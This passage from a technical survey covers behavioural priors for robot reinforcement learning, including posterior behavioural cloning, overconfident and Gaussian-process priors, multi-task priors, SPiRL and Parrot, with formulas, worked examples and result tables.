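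Mixing in some random actions everywhere restores coverage but spoils behaviour that the prior already had right. If a task takes 100 steps and any random action ruins it, making 1% of actions random limits success to 37%. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some environments, cloning's performance guarantee survives only if the share of random actions is tiny and shrinks as the dataset grows. An agent might then need about AT/(H²S·log T) times as many draws as the demonstrator to find a particular action, where A is the number of actions.

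### Posterior behavioural cloning

Their own remedy adds randomness only where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's habits in doubt. It treats the demonstrator's policy as an unknown quantity and assumes, before seeing any data, that all policies are equally likely. (This is a "prior" in the statistician's sense.) Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over policies, meaning the probability of each one in light of the recordings. Averaging the action probabilities over this posterior gives

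π_post(a|s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator took action a in state s, and n(s) is the number of recorded visits. Statisticians know this as add-one smoothing. The method then mixes a small share of the posterior policy with the cloned one.

Suppose four actions are available and the demonstrator took them 3, 1, 0 and 0 times.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
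|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 90% cloning, 10% posterior | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The mixture gives action 3 a small but nonzero probability. In the KL-regularised solution, action 3 becomes as likely as action 1 once its value exceeds action 1's by about 4.1 times the prior strength α, since ln(0.725/0.0125) is 4.06.

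Replacing 5% of the cloned policy's actions with uniformly random ones would also give action 3 a probability of 0.0125. The two methods give different probabilities as data accumulate. With counts of 300, 100, 0 and 0, uniform noise would still give action 3 a probability of 0.0125, but the posterior mixture would give it only 0.00025, because 400 visits without action 3 are good evidence that the demonstrator rarely or never takes it.

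Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such a mixture keeps cloning's performance guarantee and covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with a parameter of roughly 1/(A + H), up to logarithmic factors. No method that keeps the guarantee can do much better than 1/A in general. The proof treats each state separately and counts visits to it, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that never sees the same camera image twice.

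For robots, they use two algorithms that approximate the same idea. The first estimates how uncertain the demonstrator's action is in each recorded situation:

1. Make K new datasets by drawing from the demonstrations at random with replacement, so that each one repeats some recordings and omits others.
2. Train a simple network on each dataset to predict the action from the situation.
3. In each situation, compute the covariance of the K predictions, which shows how far they disagree and in which directions.

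The second algorithm trains the prior, usually a diffusion model, by ordinary cloning, except that it adds fresh Gaussian noise to a recorded action each time it uses that action as a training target. The noise has the covariance that the first algorithm found, multiplied by an adjustable weight. The prior therefore learns a wider distribution where the K networks disagree, while the method reduces to plain cloning where they agree because the noise there is negligible.

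A simple case shows why disagreement is a reasonable substitute for the posterior. If the demonstrator's actions in one state are Gaussian with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the initial belief about the mean is also Gaussian with a variance of 1, then the variance of the belief after T recordings is 1/(1 + T). The posterior policy adds this to the demonstrator's own variance, an increase of 0.5 after one recording and 0.01 after 99. In this case, least-squares fits to suitably perturbed copies of the data are exact samples from the posterior. For neural networks, this is only an approximation, and resampling the demonstrations worked better in practice than perturbing the actions. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that actions from three policies trained separately on the same data spread more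 widely than actions from one cloned policy, which clustered tightly.

### How much posterior cloning helps

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, and on 16 Libero tasks. They compared it with plain cloning and with cloning plus uniform noise, whose size they tuned. The table gives success rates, in per cent, after one type of further training, best-of-N. The robot samples several actions from the prior and takes the one rated highest by a value function learned from 2,000 trial runs.

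| Task | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Uniform noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 20 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Can | 300 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square | 300 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, average | 25 per task | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

The gain is large on Libero and within the margin of error on Square. With only 1,000 trial runs, uniform noise did slightly better than posterior cloning on Can, at 77.9% against 75.0%. Before further training, posterior and plain cloning performed about equally well, averaging 23.5% and 22.2% on Libero, so the wider distribution didn't noticeably harm the starting policy.

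The researchers also tried DSRL, which learns to choose a diffusion model's starting noise, and DPPO, which changes the model's weights. They trained these priors on only 5 demonstrations for Lift, 10 for Can and 30 for Square. With DSRL, posterior cloning clearly beat both alternatives on Square. Its gains on Lift and Can were modest, though it reached 75% success with roughly half the samples that plain cloning needed. With DPPO, posterior cloning again needed about half the samples on Square.

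Both kinds of prior were trained on ten demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice runs with best-of-N, plain cloning improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and posterior cloning from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, plain cloning improved from 2 to 10 and posterior cloning from 4 to 16. With 20 trials each, two equally good policies would show a gap at least as large as 10 versus 16 about one time in ten, so the banana result is weaker evidence than the corn result.

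The benefit depends on demonstrations being scarce. Wagenmaker and colleagues deliberately limited their number to leave room for improvement. When they varied the number for Square, plain cloning followed by DSRL caught up at 50 demonstrations. The theory predicts this, since more data leave less doubt about what the demonstrator does. The noise weight also needed some tuning. The researchers recommend a value of 1 but used weights from 0.25 to 4 in different experiments, and too large a weight lowered success both before and after reinforcement learning.

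In an experiment on Lift, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one prior to collect the practice data and another to supply the actions to choose from afterwards. When plain cloning collected the data and posterior cloning supplied the actions, the success rate was 82.7%, about as good as using posterior cloning for both. With the roles reversed, it was only 29.4%. At least on this task, posterior cloning's wider prior helped by offering better actions to choose from and gave no benefit in collecting data.

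Two groups have since tested posterior cloning against their own alternatives and found different weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found that it raised pass@10 on several simulated tasks but lowered pass@1 on some. They suspect that the noisy action no longer fits the situation it is paired with. They instead trained a generative model to produce new situations and actions together, and used these as half of the training data. This raised pass@10 further and kept pass@1 at least as high as with plain cloning.

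Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, argue that noise drawn separately at each moment makes a robot dither instead of trying something different. They tested priors on tasks that the demonstrations did not include. In one, a simulated robot had to move a cube from unfamiliar starting positions, and neither plain nor posterior cloning succeeded, however many attempts it made. After further training with DSRL, the two performed very similarly. Hong and colleagues instead add noise to the prior's input, the observation or instruction. With a little noise, the prior confuses similar situations and uses whole sequences of actions from them. With maximum noise, it can't distinguish between situations and draws on the entire dataset. Reinforcement learning then sets how much noise to use at each moment. This method solved both the cube task and a large maze almost every time. They warn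 that using actions from other situations can be unsafe, and recommend a safety filter.

Posterior cloning is designed to cover what the demonstrator might do in the recorded situations, and it adds noise only to recorded actions. The unfamiliar tasks fall outside that scope. In an unfamiliar situation, the width of the prior still depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### False confidence away from the data

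In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained Gaussian priors on demonstrations for several simulated bodies, including a five-fingered hand that opens a door. The variance was modest near the demonstrations but fell almost to zero away from them, and it kept falling as training went on. A sensible prior would have a small variance near the demonstrations and a larger one elsewhere, where it has no evidence about what the expert would do. The cloning objective doesn't constrain the variance in places without data, and the network uses its capacity to fit the recordings.

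For Gaussians with one action dimension, the KL penalty is α times

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½,

where μ and σ are the policy's mean and standard deviation, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the prior's. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean differs from the prior's by 0.2. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is 1.61 + 0.10 − 0.50, or about 1.2 nats. If it is 0.01, the divergence is −2.30 + 250 − 0.50, or about 247 nats. The two policies are equally far apart in both cases. Only the prior's stated certainty has changed.

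The gradients that train the policy grow even faster. They contain the slope of ln π₀(a), which is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀². For an action 0.2 from the prior's mean, the slope's magnitude is 0.8 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. A term this large overwhelms any reward signal, so the agent moves towards the prior's predicted action in the situations where that prediction is least reliable.

To test this, Rudner and colleagues took a prior that earned 60% of the best possible return, kept its mean, and set its variance to a constant 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or collapsed. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

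Common fixes were inadequate. Rewarding the prior for randomness during cloning, or penalising large network weights, still left the variance higher near the data than away from it. Setting a minimum variance prevents infinite penalties, but the prior remains as certain in unfamiliar places as in familiar ones. The baselines in the study already had a minimum of about 0.01. A Laplace distribution, which gives extreme actions more probability than a Gaussian does, helped slightly on a four-legged robot, but the simulated hand still learned nothing useful. Averaging several networks reduced the collapse but did not fully prevent it.

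### A prior whose uncertainty grows with distance

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing each new situation with every recorded one. A function k(s, s′), called the kernel, measures how similar two situations are. In the simplest form, the variance of the predicted action is

σ₀²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, D) · k(D, D)⁻¹ · k(D, s),

where D stands for all the recorded situations. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is what similar recordings remove. With a single recording at distance d and the common kernel exp(−d²/2), the variance is 1 − exp(−d²). It is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3. Far from the demonstrations, the prior returns to full uncertainty by construction.

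An agent with this prior stays close to the expert near the demonstrations and has room to explore elsewhere. From 25 demonstrations, the simulated hand learned to open the door with a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. The best earlier method, AWAC, needed four times as many interactions, and most others learned nothing useful. On a second task, turning a pen in the hand, the method matched or beat all the alternatives. It also beat the other methods on three simulated walking and running robots, each with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps.

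A further experiment showed that the variance was the cause. All the priors had the same mean and differed only in how they estimated the variance. Simply imitating the demonstrations with that mean opened the door about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the agent reached nearly 100% success. With variances from neural networks, including averaged ones, it reached at most 20%, much worse than imitation alone, and later declined.

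The method also needed few demonstrations. On a simulated running robot, it learned as well from one demonstration as from 15. But the time needed to evaluate the prior grows with the square of the number of recorded points. With 1,000 points, a round of training took 16 seconds, compared with 12 for a neural network. With 15,000 points, it took 47 seconds.

These experiments used compact descriptions of the robot's state, and Rudner and colleagues left camera images to future work. Many robot priors now take images and use diffusion or flow models, to which the Gaussian formula doesn't apply. These priors can still be overconfident, but in a different way. Sun and colleagues found that late in training, a diffusion prior's errors on new demonstrations rose most where it had seen few similar observations. Hong and colleagues trained a prior to navigate a maze, then gave it an unseen goal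 in a larger maze. When the prior was far from the goal, its samples clustered tightly around movements that led further away.

### Checks before reinforcement learning

Validation loss, the usual test of a cloned model, measures how closely the model's predictions match demonstrations held back from training. It can miss both faults. Pan and colleagues found that models with the same validation loss differed in success, partly because a robot soon meets situations unlike those in the demonstrations.

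The designer can look for missing actions by running the prior repeatedly from each of several fixed starting positions and comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k. Later training can learn almost nothing from a position where every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues compared early and late versions of the same prior with similar pass@1 but different pass@k. In one test, they had each version attempt a simulated threading task, then trained a new policy on the original demonstrations plus that version's successful attempts. The policy from the early version had a pass@1 of 37% and a pass@32 of 89%, compared with 32% and 81% for the policy from the late version. The early versions also led to better results under reinforcement learning. Pass@k is less useful for comparing priors whose pass@1 differs widely, since the better choice then depends on the task and on how much further training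 the designer can do.

Repeated attempts are expensive on a real robot, so Sun and colleagues also devised a way to choose among versions of the prior from different points in training using only recordings. For each held-back situation, the method samples many actions from the prior and sorts them by their distance from the demonstrator's action, which is the error. The smaller errors show whether the prior can still produce something close to the demonstrator's action, and the larger ones show how bad its typical mistakes are. During training, the small errors reach their minimum first and then grow, while the large ones keep shrinking. The method puts both on a common scale and chooses the version for which the larger of the two scaled values is lowest. Using only the closest sample would stop training too early, because a widely scattered prior often produces one action near the demonstrator's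 by chance.

This was tested on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, using 680 demonstrations for training and 60 for validation. The validation check selected the prior from round 46 of 200. Over five attempts from each of 20 starting positions, that prior beat the final version by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5.

To detect false confidence, the designer has to test the prior on situations unlike those in its training data. Holding back random moments from each recording isn't enough, because almost every one has a near-identical neighbour in the training set. The designer should hold back whole situations, such as certain starting positions or objects, and divide each of the prior's errors there by the standard deviation it predicted. The squares of these ratios average about 1 for a well-calibrated Gaussian and are larger for an overconfident one. For example, an error of 0.2 with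 a predicted standard deviation of 0.01 gives a squared ratio of 400.

Diffusion and flow priors don't output a standard deviation, but the designer can check whether they are too narrow by training two of them on separate halves of the demonstrations, as Sun and colleagues did to detect overfitting. If the two priors' predictions in a new situation are much further apart than the samples from either one, at least one prior is too narrow there. With a Gaussian prior, the designer can test this more directly by computing the KL penalty and its gradient for a slightly different policy in situations a short way off the recorded paths. If the divergence there is hundreds of nats, the prior will overwhelm the reward as soon as the agent leaves those paths.

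## Learning a prior from many tasks

A prior fitted to demonstrations of one task may contain little that helps with another. An agent that will face new tasks needs a prior that captures what their solutions have in common, such as walking, grasping or moving through doorways. Some researchers train this prior alongside agents as they learn a set of tasks, so that the prior and the agents improve together. Others fit the prior to logs of behaviour from many earlier tasks before the agent starts on a new task.

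### Hiding information from the prior

*Distral*, the joint training algorithm of Teh and colleagues, uses a shared prior that does not receive the task's identity. The KL penalty pulls every task's policy towards this prior, so what one agent learns can reach the others. When one agent learns to get through a door, the prior gives that movement more probability, and the other agents try it more often.

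In 2019 Galashov and colleagues extended the idea to other hidden inputs. Divide the policy's inputs into a part D that the prior also receives and a part G that it does not. The penalty becomes

α · KL(π(·|G, D) ‖ π₀(·|D)).

What the prior can learn depends on D. If D contains only the agent's past actions, the prior can learn a rhythm of movement. If D contains the positions and velocities of the body's joints (proprioception), the prior can learn a gait. If D also contains the position of an object, the prior can learn to approach it. The method also works within a single task, as long as something hidden, such as the location of the goal, varies between episodes.

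As with the task's identity, the smallest possible average penalty is α times a mutual information, here between the hidden inputs and the action given D. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that penalizing reliance on the hidden inputs may also help the policy handle goals that were not in its training.

### Training the policy and the prior together

Their algorithm adds a prior to SVG-0, an older method that improves a policy by following the slope of its value estimates. The agent stores its experience in a buffer. In each round, the algorithm draws a short sequence of steps from the buffer and updates three networks:

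1. The critic estimates Q. The value of a state is the policy's average Q there minus the KL penalty, V = E[Q] − α · KL(π ‖ π₀). In the simplest case, the critic's target is the immediate reward plus γ times V for the next state. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9, the next state's average Q is 10, the divergence there is 2 nats and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1, compared with 9 without the penalty.
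2. The policy changes to increase its average Q minus the KL penalty in the current state, plus an entropy bonus. The current state's penalty enters here and not in the critic's target, because Q describes what follows once the agent has chosen its action.
3. The prior changes to reduce KL(π ‖ π₀) in the same states, while the policy stays fixed. This step is supervised learning with the policy's action probabilities as labels, and researchers call it distillation.

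The buffer holds experience from older versions of the policy. The critic's target therefore also includes corrections from later steps, which count for less when the current policy is unlikely to repeat the stored actions. In the first two updates, the algorithm computes the penalty from a delayed copy of the prior, which it refreshes periodically. Tirumala and colleagues found that such copies made learning more stable.

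Because the prior lacks the hidden inputs, distillation moves it towards the mixture derived earlier.

### A box, two targets and a local optimum

Tirumala and colleagues tested the choice of inputs on an ant, a simulated four-legged body with eight controllable joints. The ant had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. The box, the targets and the ant started in random places. Each sub-task earned 10 points and completing both earned a bonus of 50, so the maximum score for an episode was 70. The ant earned nothing for partial progress within a sub-task.

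Most agents learned only the easy half of the task. They walked to their target, collected 10 points, and never discovered that moving the box also earned points. A prior helped agents escape this local optimum by keeping them trying useful movements, but how much it helped depended on its inputs. The agent learned fastest when its prior received proprioception and the position of the box. A prior with all the policy's inputs did worse than priors with only some of them.

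To see what the priors had learned, the researchers let them control the ant directly. When the prior received only proprioception, the ant wandered in no particular direction. When the prior also received the box's position, the ant walked up to the box and pushed it around. When the targets were added instead, the ant walked towards them. Random exploration with the box prior therefore covered the part of the task that most agents missed.

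That advantage is specific to this task. Tirumala and colleagues point out that if touching the box brought a penalty, the prior that walked towards targets might work better. On three other tasks, every prior they tried sped up learning, and priors with partial information again did better than those with full information. On the two tasks that involved only walking, priors given only proprioception tended to work best. The paper's curves average five runs of each method at its best settings, which may favour methods with more settings to tune.

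### When the policy departs from the prior

In another experiment, a simulated humanoid had to reach a target that moved to a new place each time. The prior received only proprioception. The divergence between the policy and the prior was low while the humanoid walked steadily towards a target. It rose sharply when a new target appeared and the humanoid had to turn, then fell again as the humanoid settled into its new direction.

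The hidden target affects the humanoid's actions most when it turns, so the penalty is concentrated there. The coordinated joint movements that keep it upright incur little penalty because they are much the same whatever the target. When the researchers ran the prior on its own, the humanoid walked forward in various directions and occasionally turned sharply. The prior had learned that turns happen but had no information about when to make them.

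### Priors with memory

A prior can also learn the usual order of events. Tirumala and colleagues trained an agent to visit a sequence of targets, where the probability of each target coming next depended on the last two visited. Only the policy, not the prior, received the identity of the next target. They compared a prior without memory with one built on an LSTM, a network that keeps a summary of earlier inputs.

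The new task was to visit four targets in a fixed order, with no indication of which came next. Each correct visit earned 10 points, and completing the sequence earned a bonus of 50. With no further training, the prior with memory earned 82 points on average, while the prior without memory earned 34. The prior without memory visited targets roughly uniformly at random, even though the researchers had given it an extra input recording its progress through the sequence. Agents that started from the prior with memory also learned the new task faster.

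The researchers chose a sequence that the training rule made more likely than chance. If the rule had made the sequence rare, the prior would presumably have had the opposite effect by steering the agent towards the wrong targets.

### Priors with two levels

A single Gaussian tends to average distinct ways of acting, as it did in the last section's example of the post. This is a bigger problem when the prior is learned from many tasks. When the researchers varied the hidden goal in a box-pushing task, the policy's actions formed several clusters, and the Gaussian prior spread across all of them.

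They therefore divided both the policy and the prior into two levels. The high level chooses a code z, and the low level turns the code and the current situation into an action. Computing the exact KL divergence would mean averaging over every code that could have produced an action, so the algorithm uses an upper bound:

KL(π(a) ‖ π₀(a)) ≤ KL(π(z) ‖ π₀(z)) + E[ KL(π(a|z) ‖ π₀(a|z)) ].

The right-hand side is the divergence between the joint distributions of codes and actions. Ignoring the codes can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the left-hand side can't be larger. If the policy and the prior share the same low level, the last term is zero and the agent is penalized only for choosing codes that are unusual under the prior.

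Research on simulated humanoids had already used this design. In *Neural Probabilistic Motor Primitives for Humanoid Control* (2019), Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues learned a continuous space of movements, so that a high-level controller could later solve tasks by choosing points in that space. The prior that Tirumala and colleagues took from this work makes each code resemble the previous one:

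zₜ = ρ · zₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · noise.

With ρ = 0.95, codes ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.60, so random draws from this prior produce sustained movement instead of unrelated twitches. Merel and colleagues had obtained promising results with this prior, but in the walking and box-pushing tasks of Tirumala and colleagues it did worse than one that drew each code independently.

The two-level priors fitted the policies much better than flat ones. When the ant had to push one box to one target, the average divergence was 2.64 nats with two levels and 11.35 with a flat Gaussian. The difference in learning speed was clearest on harder tasks, such as pushing one of two boxes to one of two targets, and when the agent moved to a new task. But with an ant that had to visit targets in sequence, two levels gave no advantage, and the researchers could not explain why.

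Transfer could also slow learning, as it did when a flat prior from the two-box task was used for a new task of bringing the boxes together. The researchers found that some of their priors came from training runs that had gone badly, and learning improved when they discarded these. Before reusing a prior, it is therefore worth checking how well the agents used to train it solved their own tasks.

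### How much information the prior should have

Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a principled way to choose the prior's inputs. They proved two results that pull in opposite directions. More inputs allow the prior to predict the policy more accurately on the old tasks. But more inputs also make the data from a new task look less like the data from the old ones. If p and q are the distributions of the inputs in the old and new tasks, and c is a subset of all the inputs b, then

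KL(p(b) ‖ q(b)) ≥ KL(p(c) ‖ q(c)).

The left-hand side equals the right-hand side plus the average divergence of the remaining inputs given c, which can't be negative. So a prior that depends on the last 20 steps will often receive histories unlike any in its training data, even if each individual step resembles ones in that data.

They tested this trade-off in a maze and in a block-stacking task. In the maze, the agent starts in a hallway and must travel to the end of certain corridors and back, in a set order. A scripted controller supplied 4,000 runs through two corridors in random order. For stacking, another script supplied 17,500 runs of placing one block on a heavier one. The new maze tasks were a particular sequence of two corridors with a reward only at the end, and a sequence of four corridors with a reward for each half-corridor. The new stacking task was to stack all four blocks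 in order of weight. The table gives the average scores over seven runs.

| Inputs to the high-level prior | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned prior | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Current observation | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
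| Twenty steps with a learned mask | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

Every agent in the table used the same low-level skills and had 150,000 steps to learn the new task. Agents without skills or a prior scored almost nothing, even with a million steps. The prior needed some history as input, because it can't learn a habit such as never entering the same corridor twice from the current observation alone, but twenty steps of history were too many.

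The last row shows APES, Salter and colleagues' own method. APES gives the prior the whole 20-step history but multiplies each input by a learned weight between 0 and 1. A penalty on the entropy of these weights concentrates them on a few inputs. This penalty resembles the complexity penalty that Moskovitz and colleagues applied to the prior's network. The weights were concentrated mainly on recent actions, and in the maze also on the current observation, which shows when the agent has reached the end of a corridor. On the original stacking task, the masked prior was nearly as close to the policy as the unmasked one, with a divergence of 0.49 compared with 0.47, but it scored three times as high as the unmasked prior on the new task.

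A shift in the inputs does no harm if the network ignores the inputs that change. To test whether the shift was the problem, the researchers started the new task with a high-level policy trained on the old ones, so that the agent's early histories would be more familiar. Priors with longer histories generally gained more from this, as expected if the shift was the problem, although the pattern was much weaker in the four-corridor task, where rewards were more frequent. A short history also gave most of the benefit. One step of history without a mask did nearly as well as APES, though a designer would have to try several lengths to find that out.

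### Distillation in both directions

The methods so far distil the policy into a prior, which stays useful because it has less information than the policy. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the prior the same observations as the policy but trains it to prefer actions with high estimated values. The method uses a single task and no earlier data, so the prior helps the agent that produced it but has not been shown to help with other tasks.

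Their method, B2PD, fits a generative model to the actions in the agent's own buffer. The loss trains the model to reproduce those actions and, with a smaller weight, to generate actions to which the critic gives a high value. In each state, the model generates ten actions and the algorithm selects the one with the highest estimated value. It pulls the policy towards this action only if its value exceeds that of the policy's own action. The pull is proportional to the gap between the two values, divided by the average gap over the batch. For example, if a batch has two states and the selected action is better by 2 in one and no better in the other, the average gap is 1 and the weights are 2 and 0.

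Gao and colleagues ran ten trials on each of seven simulated control tasks. B2PD raised the final score by an average of 22.2% when added to soft actor-critic and 26.1% when added to TD3, another standard algorithm. With soft actor-critic, the score on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, rose from 8,672 to 13,386, but scores barely changed on two pendulum tasks where the baseline was already near the maximum. B2PD also increased training time on HalfCheetah from 6.3 to 10.6 hours. A version that generated actions without regard to their value also beat soft actor-critic, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gain came from choosing the best of several proposed actions.

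The method depends on the critic, which has little to learn from until the agent has earned some reward. Gao and colleagues therefore name tasks with sparse rewards as a limitation. A prior from earlier experience helps most in these tasks, but the paper leaves transfer between tasks to future work.

### A prior over skills from logged data

Joint training requires a reward for every task and an agent that can practise all of them. Logs of past behaviour are often easier to obtain. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduces SPiRL, a method designed for logs of states and actions without rewards or task labels.

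A skill in SPiRL is a sequence of H consecutive actions, where H is fixed in advance. Three networks learn from the logs at the same time:

- The encoder reads H recorded actions and outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes, each a list of ten numbers.
- The decoder turns a code back into H actions.
- The skill prior receives the state in which the sequence began and predicts the encoder's distribution over codes.

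The total loss is

squared error of the decoded actions + w · KL(q(z|actions) ‖ N(0, 1)) + KL(q(z|actions) ‖ p(z|s)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is the skill prior and w is a small weight. The squared error makes the codes informative, and the middle term keeps them in a compact region around zero. The last term trains only the skill prior, because the algorithm blocks its gradient from reaching the encoder. With q first in the divergence, the prior is penalised heavily for leaving out any skill that the logs contain in similar states.

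On a new task, the policy chooses a code instead of an action. The decoder expands the code into H actions, and the agent carries them all out before the policy chooses again. With skills of ten actions, a 300-step task takes 30 decisions. The agent maximises the reward collected during each skill minus α · KL(π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s)). The KL term penalises choosing skills that are unlikely in the current state under the prior learned from the logs, such as opening a microwave that is already open.

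Pertsch and colleagues compared SPiRL with four alternatives in three simulated environments. One alternative learned from scratch with soft actor-critic, and another used it to improve a cloned policy. A third had a prior over single actions. The fourth chose among SPiRL's skills without its skill prior.

The maze data consisted of 85,000 successful journeys through small random mazes. The new maze was four times larger and gave a reward only near the goal. SPiRL was the only method that reached the goal. Skills without the prior mostly drove the agent into walls.

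For block stacking, a noisy script had generated 37,000 sequences with five blocks and at most three stacking moves in a row. In a larger environment with eleven blocks, SPiRL stacked 3.5 blocks on average, and the best alternative stacked 1.5. The third environment was a kitchen, with 400 recordings of people controlling a robot arm remotely. The arm had to open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on a burner and switch on the light, and no recording contained this combination. In the runs that Pertsch and colleagues illustrate, SPiRL completed all four steps, the single-action prior completed two, and the method that used skills without a prior completed one.

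SPiRL also worked with imperfect logs. It stacked 2.0 blocks when random behaviour replaced half of the stacking data, and 1.0 when it replaced three-quarters. In the maze, the researchers replaced the expert journeys with those of a cloned policy that hit a wall 2.5 times per journey. SPiRL learned to reach the goal every time within a million steps, whereas an agent using skills without the prior had not reached it after three million.

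The length of a skill mattered more than the size of the code. In block stacking, skills of 3 actions were too short to simplify the task, and skills of 30 actions slowed learning because they created so many possible sequences to explore. Choi and Seo's *Dynamic Contrastive Skill Learning* (2025) adjusts the length of skills during learning. Gao and colleagues place it among the methods that hold a policy near a prior.

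Later results also suggest that a prior sometimes needs more input than the current state. Salter and colleagues tested an extension of SPiRL's observation-only prior, with a decoder that receives the current observation as well as the code. It never solved their two-corridor task, where one step of history was enough to score 0.80.

### Acting in noise space

SPiRL's decoder is blind to what happens while a skill is running, so the agent can't react to a slipping object until the sequence ends. (Pertsch and colleagues tried giving the decoder the state in which the skill starts, but this made learning less stable.) *Parrot*, the method that Singh and colleagues developed for robot arms, avoids the problem by choosing one action at a time. It learns a function f that turns random noise z into an action suited to the current camera image s:

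a = f(z; s).

The function is a normalising flow, a network built from simple steps that can each be run backwards. Every action therefore corresponds to exactly one noise value, and the probability density of an action has an exact formula:

π₀(a|s) = N(f⁻¹(a; s)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a; s)/∂a|,

where N is the density of standard Gaussian noise. The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the noise around that point. Training adjusts f to maximise the density of the actions in successful trials from earlier tasks.

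For a new task, the agent keeps f and learns a policy over z. At first, this policy outputs nearly random noise, which f turns into sensible movements. The policy then learns to select noise that leads to reward, much as DSRL does with a diffusion model.

An agent that learns in noise space can maximise the reward alone, without a KL penalty, which makes it easier to choose actions that are unlikely under the prior. Suppose that in some state f is a = 0.1 · z, so the prior's standard deviation is 0.1. An action of 0.8 requires z = 8. Random noise practically never takes that value, but a trained policy can output it every time. A KL penalty against the same prior would be about 32 nats for a policy centred on that action with the same standard deviation.

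Singh and colleagues say that the agent retains full control, because every possible action has a noise value that produces it. This doesn't guarantee that the policy can easily select every action. In the earlier example, demonstrators steer left or right around a post, at about −1 or +1. A flow that fitted their steering perfectly would map a band of noise less than a millionth wide to all the steering values between −0.5 and 0.5. If the post disappeared and driving straight became the best action, the policy would have to choose noise from that band. Real flows are smoother than this, but an action that the logs never contain can still be very hard to select.

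In *Parrot*'s experiments, a robot arm had to learn to handle unfamiliar objects from camera images and sparse rewards. Learning from scratch never produced a working policy. *Parrot* learned quickly and substantially outperformed earlier methods that used the same kind of prior data.

### Choosing between the approaches

| | Joint training | SPiRL | *Parrot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Practice and rewards on every old task | Logged states and actions | Logged states and actions from near-optimal trials |
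| What the agent reuses | The prior and sometimes the low-level controller | The decoder and the skill prior | The function from noise to actions |
| What the agent chooses | An action or code at each step | A code for several actions | Noise for each action |
| Actions absent from the old tasks | Possible at a KL cost, unless the low level is frozen | Limited to what the decoder can produce | Possible in principle, but sometimes hard to select |

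Joint training is feasible with a good simulator, and it lets agents help one another while they learn. On real robots, it is usually more practical to learn the prior from logged data. Singh and colleagues note that storing data from earlier tasks is much easier than having a robot repeat them. Their method also needs no demonstration of the new task, whereas imitation methods that learn across tasks usually need at least one.

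All of these methods assume that the new task resembles the old ones. Singh and colleagues require data that resembles a good solution to at least part of the new task, so a robot that has to put a bottle in a tray should have data on picking up objects. In most of the successful tests of transfer, the agent faced larger mazes, taller stacks or new combinations of kitchen steps, but it could solve each task by recombining movements it already had. Salter and colleagues make the assumption explicit by freezing the low-level skills, and they suggest that the assumption becomes safer as the old tasks become more varied.

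Tirumala and colleagues tested a task for which previously learned movements were not enough. An ant that had learned to walk to targets had to run along a corridor and cross a gap whose width varied between episodes. Its walking movements carried it over small gaps but not large ones. The agent never learned to clear the large gaps reliably when its policy shared a fixed low-level controller with the prior. It learned to jump gaps of every width when the policy had a separate controller that the KL penalty only kept close to the old one. Starting this controller from the old one's parameters made little difference.

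## Using the prior during training

In the last experiment, the ant learned to jump wide gaps only once departing from its old movements was penalized rather than forbidden. A designer with a finished prior always has to decide how closely the agent must follow it and how to enforce this.

In *GSBR*, Xu, Berg and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of improvement an agent may need. For example, a robot may have to pick up a cup beside a bowl, when its prior leads it to reach for either object. The robot first has to stop reaching for the bowl, which Xu and colleagues call mode selection. Every grip on the cup sampled from the prior may also be slightly off, in which case the robot has to learn a grip slightly different from any the prior produces. They call this local refinement. The common ways of attaching a prior differ in how freely they allow each kind of improvement.

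| Method | What the agent learns | Choosing among habits | Refining beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | A policy that starts as the prior | Free | Free |
| KL penalty | A separate policy | At a cost | At a cost, and only within the prior's support |
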